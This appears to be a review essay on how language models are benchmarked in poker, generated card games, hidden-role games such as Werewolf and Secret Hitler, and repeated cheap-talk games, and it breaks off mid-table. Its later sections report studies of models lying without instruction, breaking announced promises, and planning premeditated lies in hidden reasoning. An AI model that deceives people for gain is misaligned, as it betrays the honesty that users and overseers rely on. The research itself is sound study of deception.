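In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf to Game Arena, where models play against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a livestreamed knockout event for the top eight poker models, but the official ranking comes from a much larger tournament in which ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model, 900,000 hands in total.

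When two language models play each other, neither has a known policy, so AIVAT could correct only for the luck of the cards. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the organizers instead dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice, and the players swapped seats and cards the second time. This removes some of the luck, but the two versions soon diverge as the players make different choices.

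The models could also learn about their opponents, because they saw a full record of the earlier hands in each sequence, including cards the opponent had folded. They were prompted to follow equilibrium play by default and to deviate when they noticed a weakness. Both players started each hand with 100 big blinds.

| Model | Result (bb/100) | 95% interval | Folds to an opening raise | Re-raises an opening raise |
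|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 23% | 31% |
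| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against every opponent and finished first, while GPT-5 mini finished last. Both usually opened with a raise, GPT-5.2 on 92% of its hands and GPT-5 mini on 98%, so aggression before the flop does not explain the ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think decisions after the flop may account for much of the difference.

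The results also depend heavily on which models took part. Every big blind a model wins comes from another model, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the losing models' combined losses. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It finished third because its wins were large. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places above it.

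A model can also beat other models without playing soundly. Grok 4 finished well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in this tournament, but it lost twice as much as Gemini did against GTO Wizard AI. The comparison is not exact, because the two tests used different prompts and stack sizes, and GTO Wizard's gave the models no record of earlier hands. Still, a reversal like this is to be expected from a very aggressive style, which relies on mistakes that a near-equilibrium program doesn't make. Grok 4 re-raised more than half the time when it faced an opening raise, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say this worked mainly against weaker opponents.

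*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) gives newer Game Arena ratings for 28 models, with poker results up to October 8, 2026. It uses Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' ratings gives the share of matches each should win, and sets the lowest-rated model at 0. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417, GPT-5.5 with 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 379. The uncertainty intervals of the top three overlap. GPT-5.2, the February winner, has 363, so GPT-6 Astra should win about 61% of 100-hand matches against it. Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have ratings for other games but not for poker.

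These ratings depend on who won each match, regardless of the margin. A model that wins many matches narrowly can therefore rank above one that earns more chips overall, which makes the new ratings hard to compare with the February results.

### How many hands a ranking needs

Game Arena's margins of error can be used to estimate roughly how precise smaller contests are. After 180,000 hands per model, the margins were between 4 and 12 bb/100. They shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so after 3,800 hands they would have been about seven times as large, or between 28 and 83 bb/100.

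The developer Max Pavlov organized PokerBattle, a public contest of about that size, in 2025. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports that nine models played 3,799 hands over five days with play money and blinds of $10 and $20. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports profits of $36,691 for o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok, or about 48, 44 and 38 bb/100. The gap between first and second place was about 150 big blinds in total, so a single large pot could have reversed it. In the much larger Game Arena tournament, o3 also finished ahead of the other two, but Grok 4 finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

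A contest of this size can still reveal obvious weaknesses. Llama 4 lost its entire bankroll. TechRadar reports that many of the models' bluffs came from misreading their own hands, so counting every bluff would have overstated how many were deliberate.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) shows how much results vary between short games. In it, 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten, in games of 100 hands. The model that finished first with one seating order went out early with another, and when the testers changed only the shuffles, the same model's final chip count varied widely. GPT-5.2 ranked first here too, which makes its February win more convincing. As in Game Arena, models with very different styles did well.

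*Poker Arena* (2026) uses even fewer hands. It scores seven models on nine aspects of play, based on 50 tournaments totalling 1,000 hands. Four models each led on at least one aspect. The paper presents this as evidence that models have different strengths, but chance could easily produce the same pattern in so few hands. The paper also reports that memory of earlier play helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

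### Games that no model has seen

Another drawback of hold'em as a test is that people have written so much about it that a model may know good starting hands from its training data. GENSTRAT, by Shadarevian and colleagues, avoids this problem by using generated card games. It compares models with the equilibrium in the games that could be solved, and also reports a tournament on all 50 games, with twelve models and 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September.

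One of the games uses a deck of eight cards and gives each player three. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Later, both players draw another card, and the one with more chips gets another look. At the end, a pair of jacks earns a bonus and each king counts against the player holding it.

Shadarevian and colleagues used simulated players to measure five kinds of difficulty:

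| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations the players can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best action depends on later cards and moves |
| Opponent dependence | How much the relative value of actions depends on the opponent |
| Information | How much players gain by taking their own cards into account when planning |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best action costs |

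GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin. Temporal contingency separated the models most. The gap between the top models and the weakest was 1.89 chips per game larger in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the third with the least. Part of this difference may reflect higher stakes in the harder games. On the eight hardest games overall, the gap between first and last was 1.7 times as large as on all 50, but only 1.35 times as large after adjusting for payoff size.

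Because the games were new, the ranking must reflect skills that transfer. To see how far they transfer, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the models' strength on ten more generated games before anyone had played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.83 for ten generated games without betting, and 0.95 for the combined results of six other new games, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation. A game's similarity to Kuhn or Leduc poker did not predict how well it reproduced the ranking.

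General ability could explain some of this agreement, since a strong model tends to do well at everything. Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the models' ratings on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. After this adjustment, the correlation for the six other new games was still 0.90, but with only ten models its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

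The tournament gives less support to the idea that strong models win by anticipating their opponents. A language model scored 9,778 written explanations of moves for reasoning about private information, planning and the opponent. Reasoning about private information or planning was associated with larger winnings in games where that factor mattered more. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such link, even in games where the opponent mattered more. This may reflect the format more than the models, which played single deals with no memory of earlier ones and so had little information about their opponents.

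Skill at these games also does not guarantee skill at hold'em. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the top four in the generated games, but it ranks 27th of 28 in Game Arena's October poker ratings, and GPT-5.4 ranks 19th. Game Arena's matches are long and include a growing record of earlier hands, which a model that plays single deals well may still have trouble using.

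## Hidden-role games played in conversation

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to an opposing side, and players make most of their moves by talking, unlike in poker, where they communicate through bets. No solver can list everything a player might say, so testers have no computed policy to compare a model with. They score deception in other ways, and their conclusions can depend on which score they use.

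Researchers have used Werewolf more than any other game of this kind. The Game Arena version has eight players: two werewolves who know each other's identity, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's identity, and the Doctor tries to protect someone. Each day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate one player. The village wins by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half the surviving players.

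### Four ways to score a lie

Suppose a werewolf named Ann announces that she is the Seer and that Ben is a werewolf. The village votes Ben out, and the werewolves go on to win.

The simplest score is the win rate by role, which counts this game as a success for the model that played Ann. But the win may have come from her partner's play or the villagers' mistakes. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a win that took little skill. After training on Werewolf, a model's villagers repeated their Seer's speech word for word. One of them, Shirley, repeated the complaint that others were targeting Shirley. They voted out a werewolf and won. In a game of The Chameleon, the same model copied another player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player.

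A tester can instead check each statement against what the speaker knows. Ann's announcement contains two lies, since she is not the Seer and knows Ben is not a werewolf. This method misses true statements that mislead, and it can't classify vague ones such as "Ben seems nervous". Knowing the speaker's role isn't enough to identify a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes 1,673 Werewolf statements by players on the deceiving side in which a model judge found no falsehood. The researchers chose that number to balance their data, so it doesn't measure how common such statements are.

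A third approach is to ask everyone privately for a provisional vote before and after Ann speaks. If three villagers switch their votes to Ben, her speech probably had an effect. But honest speeches change votes too, so the tester still has to check whether she lied. Being asked repeatedly may also make players think harder than they otherwise would.

Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, uses a related measure for the board game Secret Hitler. After each round, players are asked what role they think each other player has. The deceiver gets full credit if a player answers "unknown", although an undecided player does not hold a false belief.

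Finally, people or models can label the transcripts. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* does this for 1,100 games of Among Us, in which crewmates complete tasks while impostors try to kill them without getting caught. All the players were Llama 3.2, a 2024 model. On a sample of 50 statements, two people agreed on the type of deception 73% of the time, and Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. Gemini then labeled the whole set, classifying 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) and 2.2% as false.

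Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong about the speaker's purpose. The Among Us results also apply these labels to crewmates, who have no secret role to hide, so some of the "equivocation" may be ordinary vagueness. Checklists of verbal cues have a similar problem. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf speeches written by models, takes its candidate cues from research on human liars but cautions that this research does not validate them for models.

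### Game Arena's Werewolf ratings

Raw win rates are especially misleading in Werewolf because the two sides do not have equal chances of winning and each player depends on teammates. If werewolves win most games, a model that often draws that role will look strong. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore use a game-theoretic rating that estimates how much each model contributes in each of the four roles. These contributions add up to a net rating, where zero is break-even. They fitted the ratings to 31,472 games between ten models available in February 2026.

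Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions both as werewolves and on the village side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 mini had strongly negative contributions in every role.

In Google's announcement of the results, Kelly credits the two Gemini models with noticing when a player's votes did not match the player's public claims, and with using these mismatches to build agreement among teammates. These are mainly skills of detection and persuasion. The Gemini models also rated well as werewolves, but the ratings do not show whether they did so by lying, keeping quiet or benefiting from weak villagers.

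Success in Werewolf did not go with success in Game Arena's poker tournament, where Gemini 3 Pro finished eighth of ten.

### Werewolf players with a list of suspects

A villager can also fail by forming a reasonable suspicion and then voting for someone else. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine-player Werewolf in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. A separate program used claims, votes and deaths to estimate the probabilities of every player's role, and the prompt showed the model the main suspects. All players in the study's 1,080 games were deepseek-chat.

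When both sides received beliefs, players' actions targeted their top suspect only 21% of the time. This figure understates how well the players used their beliefs, because it includes the werewolves. A werewolf knows its partners, so they top its list of likely werewolves, and following the list would mean attacking its own side. When only the werewolves received beliefs, the rate was 9%. When only the good side did, it was 37%, about three times the rate expected from choosing at random among eight other players.

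Even a match rate of 0.37 is not clear evidence of a belief–action gap. The probabilities were often nearly equal, so a player who had heard a revealing remark could sensibly vote for the second name on the list. The list could also influence a player without determining their target, for example by making them more cautious. Gao and colleagues therefore call the match rate a lower bound on how much the players used the beliefs.

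The good side won 39% of 200 games with the beliefs and 20.5% of 200 matched games without them. The use of the witch's poison, which can kill one player, also changed. Witches without beliefs poisoned 29 players, 22 of them on their own side, while witches with beliefs poisoned 11, four of them on their own side.

But better-informed villagers cannot be the whole explanation. The good side won 25.3% of games when only its players received beliefs, and 31.3% when only the werewolves did. Each figure comes from 150 games, so the difference could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues do not settle the cause.

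### The Chameleon: keeping a secret from one player

In The Chameleon, all the players see a list of possible words, and only the chameleon doesn't know which one is the secret word. The players take turns giving a one-word clue and then vote on who the chameleon is. If they choose correctly, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The others therefore need clues that are specific enough to show each other they know the word but too vague to reveal it to the chameleon.

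In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) work out how well different kinds of clue can perform in a game with N players and K words. They assume that the players agree on a strategy in advance and that the chameleon knows it.

Suppose first that the clues say nothing about the secret word. The group can then only guess who the chameleon is, and the chameleon can only guess the word, so

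P(group wins) = 1/N × (1 − 1/K).

With four players and 16 words, this is 15/64, or 23%.

Clues that say a little are not much better in a large group. Let α be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clues that players would give for any two secret words. Karabag and colleagues prove that the chameleon can then hold the group to

P(group wins) ≤ 1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K).

For a fixed α, both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. The chameleon can imitate the others' clues closely enough to blend in, and it is harder to identify in a larger group.

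Revealing clues also fail, because they let the chameleon work out the word. If the clues for any two words differ by at least a fixed amount, every extra player gives the chameleon more evidence. The group's chance of winning then falls exponentially with the number of players, N, even if the group always finds the chameleon.

A better strategy is to reveal information gradually. Suppose there are four players and 15 words, and each clue may name a whole set of words:

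1. The first player names 12 words that include the secret one. The next player narrows these to nine, the next to six and the last to three.
2. The chameleon must also drop three words, without knowing which to keep. It drops the secret word with probability 1/5 if it goes first and 1/2 if it goes last.
3. If it does, the others notice, stop giving information and vote for it. It then has one chance in three of guessing the word from the three it dropped.
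4. If nobody drops the secret word, everyone votes for the first player, who is as likely as anyone to be the chameleon.

The group wins at least a third of these games, compared with 23% if its clues carry no information. For larger groups, the guaranteed chance of winning is roughly proportional to log(N)/N, which falls as the group grows, but more slowly than 1/N. A larger group therefore favors the chameleon under all of these strategies, though the proofs do not rule out a better strategy.

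Karabag and colleagues then had models play 100 four-player games for each pairing, with 16 words and no discussion before the vote. These are the results when the same model played every seat:

| Model | Group identifies the chameleon | Identified chameleon guesses the word | Group wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
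| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Clues that say nothing (calculated) | 25% | 6% | 23% |

The models were good at finding the chameleon, but their clues gave away the word, so every model would have done better by giving meaningless clues. With GPT-4.1, the first clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time, so more careful clues from later players could not have helped much.

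The losses also grew with group size, as the theory predicts. Llama's groups won 14% of games with three players and 3% with eight, while they would have won 31% and 12% by giving meaningless clues.

Prompting Llama's group to give clues that were as cryptic as possible barely changed the group's win rate, which rose from 6% to 7%. The chameleon's success at guessing the word fell from 86% to 68%, but the group identified the chameleon only half as often. Karabag and colleagues found that the models' activations reflect how revealing a clue is supposed to be, and suggest that the models underestimate how much others can infer.

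GPT-5's group did worst partly because it faced the best guesser. When GPT-5 played the chameleon against other models' groups, it usually avoided identification more often than those models had when playing the chameleon in their own groups. So a model can be good at hiding its own identity but bad at keeping a shared secret.

### Secret Hitler: a winning role that needs few lies

In the five-player version of Secret Hitler, three liberals face one fascist and one player with the role of Hitler. Each round, the group elects a president and a chancellor, who choose a policy card in secret. If they enact a fascist policy, they can claim that they had only fascist cards to choose from. The fascist side wins by enacting enough fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have been enacted.

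Bauer had five open-weight models play at least 100 games each, always against four rule-driven agents. Besides wins, he measured each model's impact on the position, which a formula rates from −1 to 1 based on the policies enacted, the remaining cards, the president's powers and what players suspect about each other's roles. The impact score is the average change in this rating over the rounds in which the model was in government, with the sign set so that a positive score means the position improved for the model's side.

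| Model | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler | Impact as fascist | Impact as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% | +0.010 | +0.023 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% | +0.019 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% | −0.019 | −0.052 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% | +0.003 | −0.029 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% | −0.030 | −0.058 |

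Bauer's abstract describes the fascist impact scores as consistently negative, but three of the five models had slightly positive scores as the ordinary fascist. Four of the five had negative scores as Hitler. All of these scores are small on a scale from −1 to 1.

The models nevertheless won most of their games as Hitler. Bauer explains that Hitler's best strategy is to seem like the most agreeable liberal until the others elect him, and language models have learned to be agreeable. Helping the liberals early on lowers a model's impact score but earns it the trust it needs to win, so the score can penalize good deception. The ordinary fascist has to manipulate others more actively, and every model won less often in that role.

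Bauer also reports that the models' games were roughly 40% shorter than human games, and takes this as a sign that the models could not keep up the deception. Game length is a rough measure of this, though, because a deceiver who wins quickly also shortens the game. Most of the human games also had seven players, compared with five in the main simulations.

The study is limited in what it can show about persuasion because the opponents chose their moves using reputation scores based on actions such as enacting a policy. A language model wrote only their chat messages, so even a very persuasive speech may have had little effect on them. The human win rates (57.7% for fascists and 54.5% for Hitler) come from games between experienced people and are not directly comparable.

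### LieCraft: deception as an option

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) presents a game in which players choose whether to take the deceptive role, rather than being assigned it as in Werewolf. The game has five players and three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and defectors learn what everyone else chose.

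During a mission, players take turns secretly playing cards that help or harm it. The game shuffles the cards before revealing them, so nobody can be sure who played what. Even five cooperators who play perfectly produce three harmful cards about 9% of the time, so a defector can blame bad luck. The players talk after each round of cards and can vote to end the mission early. Finally, the cooperators decide whether to accuse someone. Defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without being correctly accused.

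The same rules appear under ten themes, including a fantasy quest, hospital triage, insurance claims and policing. Olson and colleagues varied the theme because models may have been trained on strategy guides for well-known games, and may treat deception as acceptable whenever they recognize a game. Game scholars call such a space, where ordinary social rules do not apply, the "magic circle". If only the theme changes, any difference in behavior must come from the story.

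Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 played more than 1,000 games, with at least 30 games per model in each theme. They varied enormously in how often they chose to defect:

| Model | All ten themes | Fantasy | Policing | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 14% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 13% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 15% | 88% | 0% |
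| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 78% | 77% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically, but the evidence is weak for Claude. Nearly all of its defections were in the fantasy theme and in a reversed theme about a criminal crew and undercover police, where defecting is not obviously the unethical choice. In the other eight themes, it defected about 0.5% of the time.

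The researchers measured how well deception worked by counting how often a defector outscored the cooperators. The rates ranged from about a fifth to nearly half, and Claude's was the highest. But Claude defected so rarely that its rate is probably based on only 50 or 60 missions, most of them in two themes. Claude also had the highest overall skill rating, at 33.7 on a scale where players start at 25, followed by GPT-4o at 29.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most and was among the weakest players, with a rating of 21.8.

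The third measure was how well cooperators detected defectors. With one defector among the other four players, a cooperator gets 4 points for naming the defector, loses 1.25 for naming an innocent player and gets 0.5 for accusing nobody. The models averaged about 1.1 to 1.7 points across games with different numbers of defectors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Models that were better at detecting defectors also tended to be better at defecting, although Gemini's results show that a model can be good at one without being equally good at the other.

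GPT-4o also classified what successful defectors said, and its labels closely matched human labels on 100 cases. Most models mainly tried to influence the discussion or shift blame onto others. Outright false statements made up 9% of one model's deceptive speech, 1% of another's and none of the other ten's. Each passage received only one label, so a false statement within a longer attempt at persuasion may not have been counted.

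### Why studies disagree about how well models deceive

These studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different models and measured different things.

| Work | Models on the deceiving side | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* | Llama 3.2 | Type of deception and wins | Mostly vague statements, with no reliable link to winning |
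| Bauer | Five open-weight models | Wins and impact | Strong as Hitler, weaker as an ordinary fascist |
| Olson and colleagues | Twelve models, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini | Outscoring cooperators | From about a fifth to nearly half of attempts |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Ten models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Rating by role | Both Gemini 3 models positive, GPT-5 mini strongly negative |

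*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) found that models may deceive better than people by another measure. It compared 35 games of Mafia, which is nearly the same as Werewolf, played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people. A detector that tried to name the mafia was less accurate on the GPT-4o games. GPT-4o may hide its role well, or its players may all sound alike, which would leave the detector with few clues even if none of them deceived skillfully.

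This result is compatible with the Among Us findings. A vague speaker gives a detector little evidence but may also fail to persuade anyone to vote for another player. The Among Us study found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpreted it as a response to suspicion. Longer games would also produce more equivocation and more ejections, so the pattern does not prove that suspicion made the impostors vaguer.

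Some failures are specific to weak models. Olson and colleagues found that models with up to 20 billion parameters struggled with their game, and some announced that they were defectors. They also cite a 2023 benchmark based on Avalon, another hidden-role game, in which models revealed their private information. These mistakes are poor evidence of how Gemini 3 Pro would play, let alone later models such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

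A system built for one game can play much better, as Meta's Cicero did in Diplomacy. Players of this board game negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can break their promises. Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning system. The planning system chose the moves, so Cicero's success doesn't show how well a language model would choose them.

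### What an assigned liar's role says about willingness to deceive

On one view, lies in Werewolf reveal nothing about honesty elsewhere, because every player has accepted rules that allow lying and a werewolf who confesses has failed at the game. Game Arena even prompts models to put their team's victory above their own survival. Olson and colleagues similarly attribute Cicero's play in Diplomacy to the context of the game, not to a basic drive for conquest.

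The opposing view is that role-play still reveals something important about a model. Kelly argues that Werewolf lets researchers test a model's ability to deceive and to detect manipulation, without real-world consequences. A model that cannot sustain a false story in a game is unlikely to manage it elsewhere. People also give models roles and goals outside games, such as negotiating for a company, where the other side has not agreed to be deceived.

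LieCraft offers some evidence for each view. The 12 models defected at an average rate of 40% in the fantasy theme and 27% in the others, and nine of them defected more often in fantasy. Models therefore seem to defect more readily when the scenario is obviously a game. A test that used only the fantasy theme would have badly overestimated how often Qwen2.5 defects in other themes. It would have underestimated Gemma 3 27B, which defected in 15% of fantasy missions but 88% of policing ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected at a high rate in every theme.

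Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open-weight models with weights edited to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. In at least some models, then, the choice to deceive in a game depends on the same safety training that shapes their behavior outside the game. The edited models were also worse at winning.

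Even the games with realistic themes have rules and points, and they explicitly allow deception. They come closer to measuring a model's willingness to deceive than games that assign it a deceptive role, but lies that models tell without being invited to, as in some repeated games with messages, are more direct evidence.

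## Repeated games with predictions, messages and promises

The rules of Werewolf and LieCraft openly allow deception, but other tests use games whose rules don't mention it. The players see a small table of payoffs, choose a move, and can send a message about what they have chosen or will choose. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to a move. Everyone knows the payoffs, so the only hidden information is the other players' moves and plans. Some of these games last one round. In others, the players face the same choice many times and can learn who keeps their word. Repetition also lets a player mislead through moves alone, which is the source of the deception bonus described earlier, but most of these studies look at messages.

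Testers count how often a player's message and move disagree. The message is a lie if the player has already moved and misreports the move, but if the player announces the move beforehand, it may have lied or later changed its mind.

### When a false message pays

Suppose a model plays matching pennies, in which each player chooses A or B, and wins 20 points if the choices match. The model has secretly chosen A and writes to the other player, who has not chosen yet and will believe the message. If the model truthfully writes "I chose A", the other player picks B and the model earns nothing. If it writes "I chose B", the other player picks A and the model earns 20 points.

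The lie stops working once the other player expects it. If that player assumes that every message is false, the sender earns the 20 points by telling the truth. The sender earns 10 points on average with any message if the other player ignores messages and picks at random.

In a game called Weakest Link, players gain nothing by lying. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and earn three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. If all of them announce 5 and keep to it, each earns 3 × 5 − 2 × 5 = 5. A player who announces 5 but gives 4 earns 3 × 4 − 2 × 4 = 4, and the others' earnings drop from 5 to 2. A player also loses by announcing less than it gives. If it announces 4 and the others give 4, giving 5 earns it only 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2.

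### Deception without instructions

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models on the A-or-B game, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 to small open-weight reasoning models from 2025. The prompt told each model to earn as many points for itself as possible and did not mention deception. The model made its choice, then wrote a message in its own words. Each model played every version of the game 144 times, in separate single-round trials with no memory of earlier ones. A language model and a human rater, who did not know which version had been played, recorded the choice the model claimed in each message.

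All 18 models misreported their choice at least sometimes. The highest rate in the competitive game was about half of the trials. Taylor and Bergen then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the game | Effect on the incentive to lie | Models that misled significantly less |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs become zero | Nobody can gain anything | 11 of 18 |
| The other player chooses before the message | The message comes too late to matter | 11 of 18 |
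| Both players do best by agreeing on one option (Stag Hunt) | Honesty helps both | 4 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | Lying still pays | 8 of 18 |

Most of the models misled more when doing so raised their payoff, but Taylor and Bergen list only four as sensitive to the payoffs after correcting for multiple comparisons. When reminded about lying, GPT-4 Turbo stopped misleading entirely, while Llama 3 70B still misled fairly often.

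Stag Hunt may have made less difference because players there can lie out of caution. One option is risky because it has a high payoff only if both players choose it, and the other is safe. A player who announces the risky option but takes the safe one encourages cooperation without relying on it. Models lied in this way in 244 trials and in the opposite way in 66.

Models that did better on two reasoning tests also responded more to the incentives, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.59 in four of six comparisons. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small misled much more in the competitive game than the ordinary versions. Reasoning models also receive more training of other kinds, so this doesn't prove that reasoning causes deception.

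The study measures a tendency to mislead, not success at it, because it assumes the listener trusts the messages and does not test whether anyone believed them. The tendency also depends on wording, as Llama 3 70B misled less when Taylor and Bergen spelled out what the other player knew.

### Promises the models did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In six games, each played once, the researchers told each model that it had announced a certain move, listed the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual move. On average, the nine models broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios.

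That figure covers every possible combination of announcements, all written by the researchers, so it includes many promises that no sensible player would make or keep. It therefore doesn't show that the models lied more than half the time. In Weakest Link, for example, a model might be told it had promised an effort of 5 while everyone else had promised 0. Keeping that promise would cost it 10 dollars and help nobody.

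When a model could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it could gain only by hurting the group. The models also broke promises in ways that helped neither themselves nor the group in 19.3% of the scenarios where this was possible. Some of these moves look like errors, such as catching so many fish that the stock in a shared lake collapses. Others may be bets that the other players will break their promises too.

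Another language model then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models, more than half of these explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its word. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have noticed without saying so.

### Hidden reasoning

To find out whether a model planned a lie, testers need a record of its thinking that the other players cannot see. *Effect of Private Deliberation* (2024) was an early experiment with such hidden reasoning. It paired two agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The "private" agent wrote some of its thoughts in double curly brackets, and the software removed those thoughts before passing the rest of the text to its opponent. The "public" agent had to share everything it wrote.

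Over matches of 15 rounds, the private agent earned more in the long run. It led throughout in Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down, but had only a slight advantage in a coordination game. Its lead may not be due to secrecy, because the researchers also gave it help that the public agent did not get. They told it to outsmart its opponent, and had it think through each option step by step and then work out a deceptive strategy.

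### Planned lies and changes of mind

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) used hidden reasoning to separate planned lies from changes of mind. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan with its intended move and announcement. The agents then made their announcements one after another, and each chose a move in secret. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted one another.

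Suppose an agent says it will order the cheap dish at a restaurant and then orders the expensive one. Shi and colleagues count this as a premeditated lie if the agent already planned to order the expensive dish when it spoke, and as an impulsive deviation if it planned to order the cheap one. An agent can also plan one thing, announce another and then do what it announced.

The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in groups where all agents used the same model. The share of those breaks that were premeditated is in parentheses.

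| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar: going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: a lake collapses if players catch too many fish | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must volunteer or everyone loses | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
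| Public Goods: players pay into a pool that all share | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Averaged over the six games, Llama broke 64% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 broke 48% and Claude broke 33%. But each model's rate varied so much between games that its average is a poor measure of its honesty. Claude, for example, never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where players gain nothing by lying. How often the broken announcements were premeditated also varied. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced its real plan about 80% of the time, and when it broke an announcement, it had usually changed its move after hearing the others.

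### How long lying lasts

Some models kept breaking their announcements for all ten rounds, while others almost stopped after the first:

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
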